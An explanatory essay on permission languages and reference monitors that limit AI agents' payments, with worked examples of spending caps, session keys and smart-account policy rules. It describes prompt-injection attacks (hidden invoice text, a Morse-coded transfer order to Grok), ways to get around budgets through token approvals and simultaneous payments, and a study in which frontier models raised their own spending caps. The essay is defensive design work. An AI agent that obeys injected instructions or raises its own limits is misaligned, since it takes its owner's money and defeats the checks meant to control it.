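# How expressive should permission languages for AI agents be?

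## What a permission language decides for an agent

A permission language is a notation for specifying in advance what a computer program may do. Its terms have fixed meanings, so a machine can apply them without asking a person to interpret them. Administrators have long used such notations to control which employees can open which files, and they are now used for AI agents too. An agent is an AI system that acts for someone by calling tools to do things like pay invoices, edit files or change bookings, often with nobody watching each step. The person responsible for the agent writes a policy, a set of rules that determines which actions are allowed, and the language limits what those rules can distinguish. One language may support little more than rules like "no payment above $200", while another also allows rules that depend on last week's purchases or on where the agent found an account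 number. The range of distinctions a language can draw is its expressiveness, and people who build agent systems disagree about how expressive a permission language should be.

### Why the agent cannot hold itself to the limits

Most agents are built around a large language model, which produces only text. A second program, the orchestrator, reads that text, finds a request such as "pay, Northside Paper, $64", and runs the payment tool. A single request to a tool, with its arguments (here the vendor and the amount), is a tool call. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an engineering post from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, concludes that limits on an agent belong at the tool call, because the model has no other way to affect the world.

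Telling an agent the rules instead of enforcing them fails even when nobody is attacking. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) put an airline's written policy in the prompt of a 26-billion-parameter model and ran it on a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of the tool calls that changed something, 66.3% broke the policy, or 36.8% on a more permissive reading of its clause about asking the customer to confirm. Stronger models may well do better than this small one, but an instruction in a prompt only makes an agent more likely to follow a rule, and a spending limit is supposed to hold every time.

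Prompt injection is text, placed in material the agent reads, that makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, an applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by marking user input so that the database never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) doubts that language models will ever get an equally complete fix, because instructions and data reach the model as one run of text from which it predicts what comes next. He advises assuming that some attacks will succeed and using safeguards that contain no language model to limit what the system can do. The model can't solve the problem by reading more carefully. As *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*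 (2026) points out, a model cannot tell from a message alone whether a claim of authority in it, such as "The finance director has approved this", is genuine.

### The reference monitor

A reference monitor does the checking instead. It sits outside the agent and compares every tool call with the policy before the call takes effect. The idea is much older than agents. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that some of them would be malicious and able to run any program they liked. An agent open to prompt injection is in much the same position as those malicious users, because it has legitimate access to the system but may be acting for someone else.

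Anderson set three requirements: nobody can tamper with the monitor, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for complete analysis and testing. GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, fell far short of them. It suspended its memory checks while its own supervisor program ran, and with its supporting software it came to 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to inspect.

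When an agent proposes a payment, the monitor looks up the policy and any records the policy refers to, such as a vendor list, and then allows or refuses the call. The payment tool runs only if the monitor allows it. After a refusal, the agent may try something else, and the monitor checks that call afresh. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence for such agents. Such a policy works best where calls have a clear structure. *Tether* (2026) objects that existing monitors assume known actions with explicit targets, whereas a terminal command may not reveal which files it will change.

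An agent may need no skill to tamper with a limit it can access. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of ten frontier models raised their own spending cap in at least one run, with no attacker present.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. People still frame most arguments about agents in terms of four of them.

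*Least privilege* means that a program gets only the permissions its job requires, so a purchasing agent should not have access to payroll. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this is too weak for agents, because permissions that look harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent that may pay approved vendors and edit the vendor list can pay anyone by adding them to the list.

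*Complete mediation*, which Anderson called "always invoked", means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. If the owner removes a vendor from the approved list on Tuesday, an "allow" from Monday must not still count on Wednesday.

Under *default denial* (their term was fail-safe defaults), the monitor refuses whatever the policy does not permit. They favored it because its mistakes are easier to notice. If a permission is faulty, the monitor tends to refuse something it should allow, and somebody soon complains, but a faulty prohibition tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

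*Economy of mechanism* is the principle that a design should be small and simple. Ordinary use does not include attempts at improper access, so it will not expose the errors that allow such access. Someone has to find those errors by inspection, which works only if the design is small.

### The office-supplies task

Consider an agent that buys supplies for a small office. Its owner sets six requirements, and each calls for a different kind of rule.

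| Requirement | Kind of rule | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No payment above $200 | Bound on one request | The amount in the call |
| 2. Only approved vendors | Set membership | The vendor in the call and the current list |
| 3. At most $500 a week | Running total | The sum of this week's payments |
| 4. Never the same item twice in a week | Relation between requests | Each item already bought, and when two items count as the same |
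| 5. Payment details only from the vendor register, never from an email | Origin of data | Where the account number in the call came from |
| 6. Only what the office needs, at a fair price | Purpose | What the office lacks, and what things cost elsewhere |

Checking the $200 cap and the vendor list requires only the call itself and a list to compare it with. Checking the weekly total also requires a record of earlier spending. The rule is spent + amount ≤ 500, so after $430 of spending, a $60 order passes and an $80 order fails, though both are far below the cap. Without such a rule, an agent can get around a cap by splitting a purchase, a problem *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) raises for agents in general. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which concerns agents that trade on blockchains, sets a loss limit for each batch of transactions and a separate budget for the session because individually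 acceptable transactions can still add up to a large loss. A limit on one agent's total also doesn't limit what several agents spend together. *The Irreversibility Budget* describes a hypothetical case in which fifty purchasing agents, each within its own cap, react to the same price spike and buy at once.

The ban on repeat purchases needs a different kind of memory, because a spending total does not record what was bought. It also needs a trustworthy name for each item. If the agent supplies the name, a monitor that compares text will treat "A4 paper, white" and "white copier paper (A4)" as different items. A stock number from the vendor's system would be safer. AWS makes the same distinction in its example of a discount rule, where the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model.

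The fifth requirement addresses a fraud already in circulation. On 22 October 2026 the firm Sublime Security observed fake invoices for around $88,000, aimed mostly at financial controllers, that also carried hidden text for AI agents reading the inbox. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes this text as white, one pixel high, and encoded in characters a person would not see. If the monitor can open the vendor register itself, the rule only needs a lookup to compare account numbers. In other cases the monitor has to track where each value came from. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must send the public part of a private report to one person, once. Labelling the text "public" does not establish that it came from the right report, that the address came from the company directory, or that the agent has not already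 sent it.

A tool call has no field for its purpose. A $190 desk lamp may be something the office needs, or the fourth one it has bought this year. The owner can replace the sixth requirement with proxies (a list of permitted products and a maximum price for each), or have a person or another model judge it when the purchase comes up.

### Loopholes and over-blocking

Let W be the set of actions the owner would accept, and P the set the policy allows. An action in P but outside W is a loophole. For example, the first five requirements still let the agent buy a $190 espresso machine that nobody asked for, from an approved vendor, using the account number in the register. The policy over-blocks when it refuses an action in W. If Monday's box of paper arrives soaked and the office needs another on Wednesday, the rule against repeats stops the order.

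A single rule can permit harmful actions and block legitimate ones. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues let an agent pay only accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. No payment reached the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack trials the agent sent the money to a payee already in the history, which the rule permitted. The rule also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a monitor kept an agent from deleting any file outside the permitted area in 1,350 trials. Yet in 31 of 42 trials designed to make the agent misuse authority it legitimately held, the agent deleted files inside that area. The monitor enforced its policy correctly, but the policy had no rule about which permitted deletions made sense. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note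 that their own monitor likewise cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy.

A language's expressiveness determines which sets P an owner can choose from. Suppose a language can cap the size of each payment and the number of payments per week, but not their total. To guarantee the $500 limit, the maximum payment times the maximum number of payments must not exceed $500. If the owner allows two payments of up to $200, the monitor refuses the third of five $60 orders, even though all five total only $300. If the owner allows ten payments of up to $50, the monitor refuses a $120 toner cartridge. An owner who avoids these refusals by allowing ten payments of up to $200 lets the agent spend up to $2,000 a week.

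### Three meanings of "verifiable"

People who favour simple languages usually say that simple policies are verifiable. The word covers three separate properties.

Even the best permission language cannot ensure that the check runs on every route the agent can act through. That depends on how somebody has wired up the system. If a purchasing agent has a web browser with a saved card as well as a payment tool, it can check out on a shop's site without calling the payment tool. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, stress that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits, and that agents often have other routes, such as opening a network connection directly. They treat coverage as something to measure on the running system.

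A permission language can also be analysable, which means that a program can establish what a policy allows across all possible requests, for instance whether any payment above $200 could ever get through. Testing a thousand sample payments does not answer that. The question becomes harder when permissions can change. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. The answer depends on O'Hara's present rights, whether O'Hara may change the file's access list, and whether O'Hara may change who may change it. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that such questions are hard to decide in general, unless the designer restricts what the permission system can do.

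The last is that a person can read the policy and tell whether it matches what they want. Saltzer and Schroeder called this psychological acceptability and warned that people who must translate their wishes into a very different notation will make errors. AWS says auditors without a technical background can understand policies in its language, Cedar, though it supports this with a sample policy rather than a test with readers.

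A policy can easily be readable but not analysable, or the reverse. People can read "Only what the office needs, at a fair price" without difficulty, but no program can work out what it allows. A program might be able to analyse four thousand machine-generated rules, but nobody would read them.

### The case for simple rules and the case against

One camp prefers a few simple rules that people and programs can verify. A spending cap is easy to understand, and it limits the damage whatever the agent does, even if someone has tricked it. Each added feature gives policy authors another way to write something they did not mean, and by Saltzer and Schroeder's argument, normal use will not reveal the dangerous mistakes. For this reason, AWS designed its policy language, Cedar, without loops or stored state, so a figure such as the week's spending has to come from outside the policy.

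Supporters of more expressive languages reply that a coarse policy may be verified and still be wrong. A proof that no payment exceeds $200 doesn't prevent a $190 loss. Coarse rules also block legitimate work. Owners hear about every refused order but rarely about an unwanted one that went through, so they tend to keep loosening the limits until the limits no longer protect anything.

Advocates of simple permission languages and advocates of expressive ones can both cite Saltzer and Schroeder. They recommend small mechanisms, but they also rank protection systems by what they can express, from total isolation, through lists of users for each file, to rules that users program themselves, such as allowing access only on weekdays between nine and four, or changes only when two people agree. Beyond those they place controls that still apply to information after its release, which were rare and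 incomplete in 1975. They thought these needs were real and knew that few systems met them.

If a richer permission language can express every policy that a simpler one can, its best policy is at least as close to W. But owners get a policy that somebody wrote, perhaps in a hurry, and somebody else later amended, rather than the best one available. The record of cloud access policies suggests that this can go badly. The right choice of language could also depend on the requirement. To enforce a running total, the monitor only has to keep one more number, but to track the origin of data, it has to follow every value through everything the agent does.

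## Spending limits and session keys

A spending limit is about the simplest rule a permission language can express, and blockchains provide a good example. A blockchain is a shared ledger on which whoever holds an account's cryptographic key can move its money, usually with no way to reverse the payment. A purchasing agent given that key could spend everything in the account. In a smart account, a program controls the money and can apply rules before moving it. The owner can keep the main key and give the agent a second one, called a session key, that works only within stated limits.

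### From the owner's bounds to a payment

Suppose the office keeps its money in USDC, a stablecoin (a token designed to stay worth one dollar), and the owner wants to let the agent make payments of up to $200 until the end of the year. Under Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, a standard for smart accounts, a payment could go like this:

1. The owner creates a new pair of keys and registers the public one with the account, together with the bounds: USDC only, at most 200 per payment, valid until 31 December. The agent's software keeps the private one.
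2. To pay Northside Paper $64, the software writes a request called a UserOperation. It contains the account, the action (transfer 64 USDC to Northside's address), the highest network fee the account will pay, and a serial number that stops anyone from submitting the same request twice. The software signs it with the session key.
3. A bundler, an operator that collects such requests, packs several into one transaction and sends them to EntryPoint, a shared contract. A contract is a program stored on the blockchain.
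4. EntryPoint calls the account's validation function, `validateUserOp`. The account checks the signature, looks up the bounds for that key and compares them with the request. It also returns the earliest and latest times at which the request is valid.
5. If validation succeeds, EntryPoint calls the account again, this time to make the transfer. If it fails, EntryPoint skips the request.

The smart account is the reference monitor. It holds the money, so the agent cannot reach that money by another route, whatever text the agent has read. ERC-4337 specifies when the account runs its check but leaves most of what it checks to the account's program, which might test a single number or run a hundred rules. A cap on the transfer does not count the network fee, which the account also pays unless another party sponsors it. Whatever the rules are, the agent must not be able to change its own limits.

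Ethereum's ERC-7715 covers an earlier moment, when an application asks the owner's wallet for a permission. A simplified request for the office might look like this:

```
to:          the agent's session account
chainId:     "0x01"                  (Ethereum's main network)
permission:
  type:      "erc20-token-allowance"
  data:      USDC, "0x1DCD6500"      (500 dollars, in millionths)
  isAdjustmentAllowed: true
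rules:
  type:      "expiry"
  data:      1798761600              (1 January 2027)
```

The wallet shows the request to the owner, who approves or rejects it. If the owner approves, the wallet returns a reference that the agent's software presents whenever it uses the permission.

The format has a fixed structure but no fixed list of permission types. An application and a wallet can use any type they both support, and later specifications are expected to define new ones. The type in the request above is only an illustration, and the format doesn't specify whether 500 means a total until the expiry date, a weekly amount or a cap on each payment. Expiry is the only rule that ERC-7715 defines. ERC-7715 also leaves enforcement to the wallet, so users have to trust that the wallet's makers implemented it correctly. A permission language needs terms with fixed meanings, and ERC-7715 by itself defines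 very few.

The wallet may also grant a different permission from the one the application requested. The `isAdjustmentAllowed` field in the request specifies whether the wallet may raise or lower the amount, and the application has to read the reply to find out what it received. In the specification's sample exchange, the request does not allow adjustment, but the reply grants an allowance 65,536 times the amount requested. This is presumably a mistake in the example, but a wallet's programmers could make the same kind of mistake.

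### Two wallets for agents

Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers agent wallets that hold real money. According to Circle's documentation, the owner sets four caps together: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. Each cap can be no larger than the next. For the office, these could be 200, 500, 500 and 2,000. If the owner sets no caps for a blockchain, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month there, so forgetting to set a limit is fairly safe.

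The owner can also list the addresses that the wallet may or may not pay and the contracts it may or may not call. Each list applies to one blockchain. Unlike the caps, the lists have no cautious default, so without one the agent can pay anyone, up to the caps. The caps count only USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, so they don't limit spending of any other token in the wallet. To change a policy, the owner must enter a code that Circle sends by email, which is little protection if the agent can read that mailbox. Circle does not support policies on test networks, so an owner cannot try one out with tokens that have no monetary value.

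The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced a similar product in August 2026. According to Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, a person will hold an Account Wallet and create a Virtual Wallet for each agent. Each Virtual Wallet will have an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. Papper gives the example of a $100 weekly budget for each employee's AI use. Someone who hits a limit will be able to ask a person for an override.

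None of this works yet. According to Cloudflare's documentation dated 19 August, customers could reserve a name for a future wallet, but the name could not send, receive or hold funds. Cloudflare's blog also describes the wallets in the future tense. The matching product for sellers, which charges agents for each request, is further along. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents in stablecoins* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported in September that it was in a closed test for selected US buyers and sellers, with wide availability planned by early 2027.

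Both products cover the first three requirements of the office-supplies task and not much more.

| Requirement | Circle (live) | Cloudflare (announced) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No payment above $200 | Cap per transaction | Maximum transaction size |
| 2. Only approved vendors | List of recipients | List of merchants |
| 3. At most $500 a week | Weekly cap | Allowance |
| 4. Never the same item twice in a week | No | No |
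| 5. Payment details only from the vendor register | Largely, through the list of recipients | Perhaps, if each entry fixes a payment address |
| 6. Only what the office needs, at a fair price | No | Only if a person reviews an override |

The fifth row is better than one might expect because a blockchain address is itself the account number. In a bank payment, the vendor's name and account number are separate, so a fraudster can pair a real name with a false number. If the owner copies the vendors' addresses from the register into the list of recipients, the agent cannot pay some other address that it found in an email, and the monitor never has to track where an address came from. However, the owner must update the list whenever a vendor changes its address.

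InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* calls Cloudflare's controls a budget rather than a policy, because they cannot relate one payment to another. The article says companies want rules such as never paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour. The controls cannot enforce that rule, which resembles the office's ban on repeat purchases. Another example, approval before the first purchase from a new merchant, seems possible with the announced controls, since the owner has to add a merchant to the list before the agent can pay it.

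### The arithmetic of a weekly budget

Even a simple budget has to keep track of past payments. If a session key has a $200 cap but the account checks each payment against the cap without recording it, the total is unlimited. Ten payments of $200 would all pass, for a total of $2,000.

Biconomy, a maker of smart accounts, shipped a session key module that rejected any single token transfer above the owner's `maxAmount` but kept no record of what the key had already moved. With a `maxAmount` of 100 tokens, the key's holder could send 100 repeatedly until the key expired. The security firm Zellic reported the flaw in an audit finding, *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful*. Zellic expected `maxAmount` to limit the key's total, and an owner could easily have read it the same way.

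Zellic rated the severity critical but the likelihood low, since owners were supposed to give session keys only to trusted parties, and rated the overall impact medium. That assumption is a poor fit for an AI agent that reads strangers' emails. Biconomy fixed the flaw. Zellic recommended storing one number per key, the amount already transferred, and checking it at each transfer. That number protects the office only if the owner issues one key. If several agents hold keys, the total has to be tracked across the whole account.

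Simultaneous payments can exceed a spending limit enforced with a running total. Suppose the office has spent nothing this week and the agent sends three $200 orders at once. If the monitor checks all three before the first one changes the total, it computes 0 + 200 ≤ 500 each time and allows them all, so the agent spends $600. InfoQ raises this problem for Cloudflare's allowance and notes that the company has not published how it handles parallel payments.

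The mistake is easy to make with ERC-4337 because EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them, and a bundler may accept several requests from the same account. If the account updates its spending total only when a payment executes, all three orders pass validation against a total of zero.

The fix is to check the budget and reserve the money in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The rule becomes spent + reserved + amount ≤ 500. The first order reserves $200, the second brings the reserved sum to $400, and the third fails. When a payment completes, the monitor moves its amount from reserved to spent. If the payment fails, the monitor releases the reserved amount. The monitor must therefore store the spent total and the amount reserved for each unfinished payment. A smart account can make the reservation during validation, or it can check and update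 the total again during execution.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the difference on agents that run up bills by calling language models. When several agents drew on one budget at the same time without a lock, they overspent in 30 of 30 runs. With a counter that only one of them could use at a time, they overspent in none of 30. Khan also catalogued budget overruns from public bug reports and found this fault in 11 of them. (A correct counter was enough to prevent it, though Khan also built a budget that the programming language itself stops a developer from using twice.)

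Reserving money can block legitimate payments when the price is uncertain. The exact cost of a language model call is unknown until it finishes, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a $60 order would reserve $300, and a second $60 order sent at the same moment would fail, although the two together cost $120. With more accurate estimates, the amount reserved was close to the actual cost, but estimating took one to two seconds per call. The office mostly avoids this problem if its vendors quote a full price, including delivery, before the agent pays.

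The word "week" needs defining as well. If the total resets at midnight on Sunday, the agent can spend $500 at 23:58 and another $500 at 00:02, which is $1,000 in four minutes without breaking the rule. Under a rolling limit, the monitor adds up everything spent in the last seven days, so the second $500 has to wait until the first is more than seven days old. A rolling limit can take little writing to set. In *datasette-llm-limits 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), the user writes a configuration file with the window `rolling-24h` and an amount of $1.00.

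The monitor must store more than a single total, which cannot show which dollars were spent over a week ago. It needs the time and amount of every payment in the last seven days. That list is short for an office but long for an agent that makes thousands of tiny payments. An allowance that refills steadily up to $500, at about $2.98 an hour, takes less storage. The monitor needs only the current allowance and the time of the last update, and the midnight trick no longer works. But an agent that starts with a full allowance can spend $500 at once and almost $500 more as it refills over the next week, which may be acceptable but is not the rule the owner asked for.

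### Token approvals

A less obvious gap in address lists is that they may not restrict who gets permission to withdraw tokens. To swap one token for another, an account usually lets the exchange service withdraw the tokens. It does this through an approval, a standing permission to withdraw up to a stated amount, which is recorded in the token's own contract. So when an agent approves a service to take USDC, it calls the USDC contract, and the party that may withdraw, known as the spender, appears only as an argument of that call.

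A contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls, but not the call's arguments. Suppose the owner lists the USDC contract so that the agent can make swaps, and a prompt injection then gets the agent to approve the attacker's address to spend 150 USDC. The call passes because the USDC contract is on the list. The attacker can then withdraw the money days later, directly on the blockchain and without going through Circle.

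Circle explains this gap in its documentation and partly closes it. Its caps count an approval in full when the agent submits it, so an approval for 150 USDC uses up 150 of the week's 500 even if nobody withdraws the money. This limits the damage, but an agent that carelessly approves 200 USDC for a $60 purchase uses up $140 more of the week's budget than it needs to. The recipient list is stricter because it also checks the spender for USDC and EURC. Neither measure cancels approvals that the wallet gave before the owner set the policy.

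The office can leave the USDC contract off its list, because ordinary transfers do not need it there and the agent has no reason to swap tokens. But an owner whose agent trades other tokens needs a rule that can check the arguments of any call, such as the condition trees in some policy modules for smart accounts.

Attackers have used approvals to get around much blunter controls. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, a 2026 study of emergency interventions on blockchains, describes an attack on Beets, a service on the Sonic network. According to the study, freezing the attacker's account stopped direct transfers, but the attacker signed approvals that let a different, unfrozen address move the tokens. 78.5% of the funds were lost this way.

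### The case for caps

A cap limits the loss whatever the agent intends. Papper argues that this gives the agent more freedom, because an owner who gives an agent $10 can let it try dozens of services, but would watch it far more closely with $1,000. The worst case is also easy to calculate. With a correct rolling limit of $500 a week, it is $500 for every week until somebody notices. An expiry date limits the total as well. With a 30-day session key, the agent could spend at most $2,500, in payments of $500 on days 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28.

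The argument is strongest when the payments an owner wants to allow are small and similar. An office that buys paper every week and a $1,500 printer every three years has to choose between a cap that is too high for paper and a cap that blocks the printer. Cloudflare's planned override is a reasonable solution for rare purchases, but if the agent needs an override every day, the owner is back to approving payments by hand.

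*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent's reasoning would have been hard to police. The attacker sent the wallet of Grok, a chatbot, a membership token that raised the wallet's permissions, then asked Grok to decode a message in Morse code. The message was a transfer instruction, which Grok passed to a bot with access to a wallet, and the bot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A filter would have had to recognise a payment order in Morse code, while a check on the amount and recipient would have needed to examine only the payment, provided that the membership token could not also raise the spending cap.

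In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde lost a similar sum with no attacker involved. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by its operator Nik Pash (writing as pashpashpash), describes what happened. Pash had given the agent a Twitter account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth at a time and giving it to people who begged for money online. Then its session crashed, and the new session started without the old conversation. The agent read its old logs and resumed the giveaways, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens it already owned. It bought about $300 worth for a man who had asked for $320, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent him everything.

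OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the loss at $441,000 and attributes it to a misread request. By Pash's account, the agent understood the request well enough but misread its own wallet. A limit of 100,000 tokens per gift would have blocked the transfer in either case. It would still have allowed the usual gifts, since $300 bought roughly 35,000 tokens at Pash's valuation. A list of approved recipients would not have suited Pash, who enjoyed watching the agent give money to strangers.

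A dollar limit would have required a price for the token, and that price was very uncertain. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, and that the same quantity was later worth almost $550,000. Either figure would have exceeded a $1,000 cap, so a rough price would have been enough to enforce it.

But Pash might not have set the right cap in advance. The tokens did not exist when Pash filled the wallet, and a limit on the original $50,000 would not have covered them. Caps like Circle's, which count only two stablecoins, would also have missed the transfer. To stop it, the policy would have had to block transfers of any token it did not list, a form of default denial. Pash would then have had to add the new token, with a limit, before the agent could give any of it away.

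## Policy modules in smart accounts

An owner whose agent only pays vendors needs only caps and address lists. If the agent also trades tokens or uses other services on a blockchain, the owner needs rules about the details of each call. A policy module, which is a contract that the owner installs in a smart account, can supply these rules. The Ethereum standard ERC-7579 defines how accounts install and call modules, so one module can work with accounts from different makers. A validator module decides whether the account accepts a request, and an executor module can start transactions from the account. In one set of modules that the security firm OpenZeppelin audited, a validator accepts a request only after enough signers have approved it, and an executor delays each operation so that somebody can cancel it.

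Smart Sessions is an ERC-7579 module for session keys. According to Biconomy's documentation, its rules can specify the contract, function and permitted arguments, along with time bounds, value limits and blockchains. The office could let its agent call the USDC contract's `transfer` function, but only to pay Northside Paper up to 200 USDC. If the owner leaves out the `approve` function, the rule also prevents the agent from authorizing another address to spend the office's USDC, which a list of permitted contracts alone would allow.

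MetaMask, a popular wallet, uses another standard, ERC-7710. The owner signs a delegation that lets the agent's account act for the owner's account within stated restrictions, and the agent's account presents this delegation when it makes a payment. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* warns that people cannot read plain delegations and that one without restrictions can expose the whole wallet. MetaMask's browser extension therefore will not sign plain delegations. It instead offers a few fixed types of permission and shows the user a readable form with fields such as an amount, a start time and a period. In MetaMask's example, an app may spend 10 USDC a day for a month to buy ether. Those three fields can limit the app to 10 USDC a day but cannot require it to spend the money on ether.

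### A policy as a tree of conditions

Gnosis Guild's Zodiac Roles contract supports much finer rules. It sits between the agent and the account and forwards only the calls that the policy permits. According to the developers' *Zodiac Roles Modifier*, the owner creates a role, assigns it to an address, and chooses which contracts, functions and arguments the role may use.

A call reaches a contract as a string of bytes. The first four identify the function and the rest hold its arguments, so to test an amount, Roles has to know where the amount sits and how to read it. In version 2, which Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* documents, a condition is therefore a tree. Each node contains a test and describes the value to which the test applies. A tree for the office might look like this:

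```
USDC contract, transfer(to, amount)

Matches
├─ to:      Or
│           ├─ EqualTo          Northside Paper's address
│           └─ EqualTo          Harbour Office's address
└─ amount:  And
            ├─ LessThan         200,000,001
            └─ WithinAllowance  "office budget"
```

The amounts are in millionths of a dollar. The language has "less than" but no "at most", which explains the extra millionth. When the agent asks to pay Northside $64, Roles separates the address from the amount. The address satisfies the first `EqualTo`, so the `Or` passes. The amount is below the cap, and `WithinAllowance` compares it with what remains of the budget. Roles subtracts $64 from the allowance only if the tests pass and the transfer succeeds. The rule refers to the allowance by a key, so rules for several agents can share a budget.

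| Group | Operators in version 2 | Possible use in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | `EqualTo`, `LessThan`, `GreaterThan`, `Bitmask` (checks chosen bits) | Cap a payment or fix its recipient |
| Array | `ArrayEvery`, `ArraySome`, `ArraySubset` | Check all the recipients of a batch payment |
| Logical | `And`, `Or`, `Nor` | Accept either of two vendors |
| Allowance | `WithinAllowance`, `EtherWithinAllowance`, `CallWithinAllowance` | Limit total spending or the number of orders |

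A policy writer can easily pick the wrong array operator. `ArrayEvery` requires every recipient in a batch to be an approved vendor, but `ArraySome` requires only one, so it would allow a batch of ten payments with nine unapproved recipients.

These operators can test only what the call contains. A USDC transfer includes a recipient and an amount but no product, so the operators cannot stop the agent from buying the same item twice. If a vendor sold through a contract whose calls included a stock number, the owner could give each product its own branch with an allowance of one call a week, but a catalogue of 300 products would need 300 branches.

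### Approved tokens at a ruinous price

Gnosis Guild's worked example is a swap on Balancer, an exchange that holds tokens in pools against which anyone can trade. The policy lets a role exchange WETH (a token worth one ether) for DAI (a dollar stablecoin), or the reverse. The root of the tree splits the call into its arguments, and the nodes below it set these conditions:

- The pool must be the WETH/DAI pool.
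- The token sold must be WETH or DAI, and so must the token bought.
- The sender and the recipient must both be the owner's account. Zodiac calls that account the avatar, so the operator is `EqualToAvatar`.

The last condition stops the agent from sending the proceeds to a stranger, but the tree has no condition on the price. Gnosis Guild's sample of a valid call, once decoded, buys one unit of DAI for up to one unit of WETH. Each unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token, so the amounts are negligible, but the policy would also allow the agent to offer 1,000 WETH for 1,000 DAI.

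Suppose a similar policy lets the agent swap USDC for DAI, each worth a dollar. The pool holds 1,000,000 of each and, like many pools, sets its price by keeping the product of the two balances constant. Ignoring fees, a sale of 10,000 USDC should return 1,000,000 − 1,000,000² / 1,010,000, or about 9,901 DAI. The call also states the minimum return that the seller will accept. If a prompt injection gets the agent to set that minimum to 1 DAI, an attacker can trade around it:

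1. The attacker sells 1,000,000 USDC to the pool for 500,000 DAI. The pool now holds 2,000,000 USDC and 500,000 DAI.
2. The agent sells its 10,000 USDC and receives about 2,488 DAI.
3. The attacker sells the 500,000 DAI back for about 1,007,506 USDC.

The attacker gains about $7,500 at the owner's expense, and the agent has not broken any rules. With a minimum of 9,800 DAI, the agent's trade would have failed and the owner would have kept the money.

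Version 2 can set a minimum return only as a fixed number, because its comparison operators test an argument against a number stored in the policy. A minimum of 9,800 DAI suits a sale of 10,000 USDC, but it blocks a sale of 500 USDC, since nobody would pay that much, and lets the agent lose half the value of a 20,000 USDC sale. The owner needs a rule that relates two arguments of the same call, such as a minimum return of 98% of the amount sold.

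The version 3 edition of Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* describes operators that can check a trade's minimum output against its input. `Pluck` refers back to a value from earlier in the tree, and `WithinRatio` checks that the ratio of two values falls within a given range. For a trade of 10,000 USDC, a minimum of 9,800 DAI is 98% and passes, while a minimum of 1 DAI is 0.01% and fails. The exchange still has to enforce the minimum when the trade runs.

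When the tokens differ in value, the rule also needs a price. Gnosis Guild's *Price Adapters* explains that a separate contract supplies the price, typically from an oracle, which is a service that makes data such as prices available on a blockchain. The owner must trust that source. Suppose WETH trades at $2,000, so 10,000 USDC should buy 5 WETH. If the oracle reports $4,000, the 98% rule allows a trade that returns only 2.45 WETH, worth $4,900. If it reports $1,000, the rule requires 9.8 WETH and blocks trades at the market price. A price adapter can also convert several tokens into dollars and count them against one budget, which then depends on the same prices.

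Even with correct prices, the ratio limits the loss on each swap, not the total loss. An agent that swaps $10,000 back and forth fifty times, losing 2% each time, ends with about $3,640. The owner can add `CallWithinAllowance` to cap the number of swaps. With a cap of five swaps a week, the same agent would lose less than 10% in a week.

### What version 3 adds and drops

Version 3 does not appear to have been released. Its documentation is on a preview site built from a development branch. In June 2026, Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* (2026), a notice from the maker of a smart account often used with Roles, mentioned only versions 1 and 2 of the module. That March, coltron.eth, in *Endowment permissions to karpatkey*, had proposed moving a large user of Roles to "the latest version", which meant updating version 2 and disabling version 1. (The toolkit that developers use to write Roles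 policies has its own version 3, which is separate.)

The new documentation drops three of the operators in the table. `EtherWithinAllowance` is no longer needed, because `WithinAllowance` can now read the amount of ether sent with a call. `ArraySubset` matched each element of a list to a different condition, so a policy could use it to limit a batch to one payment per vendor. `Nor` passed when none of its conditions held, as in "any recipient except this one". Because the comparison operators treat an address as a number, a policy author could probably still exclude one by requiring a value below or above it, but few readers would guess the purpose. The office doesn't need `Nor`, because its list of approved vendors already excludes everyone else by default.

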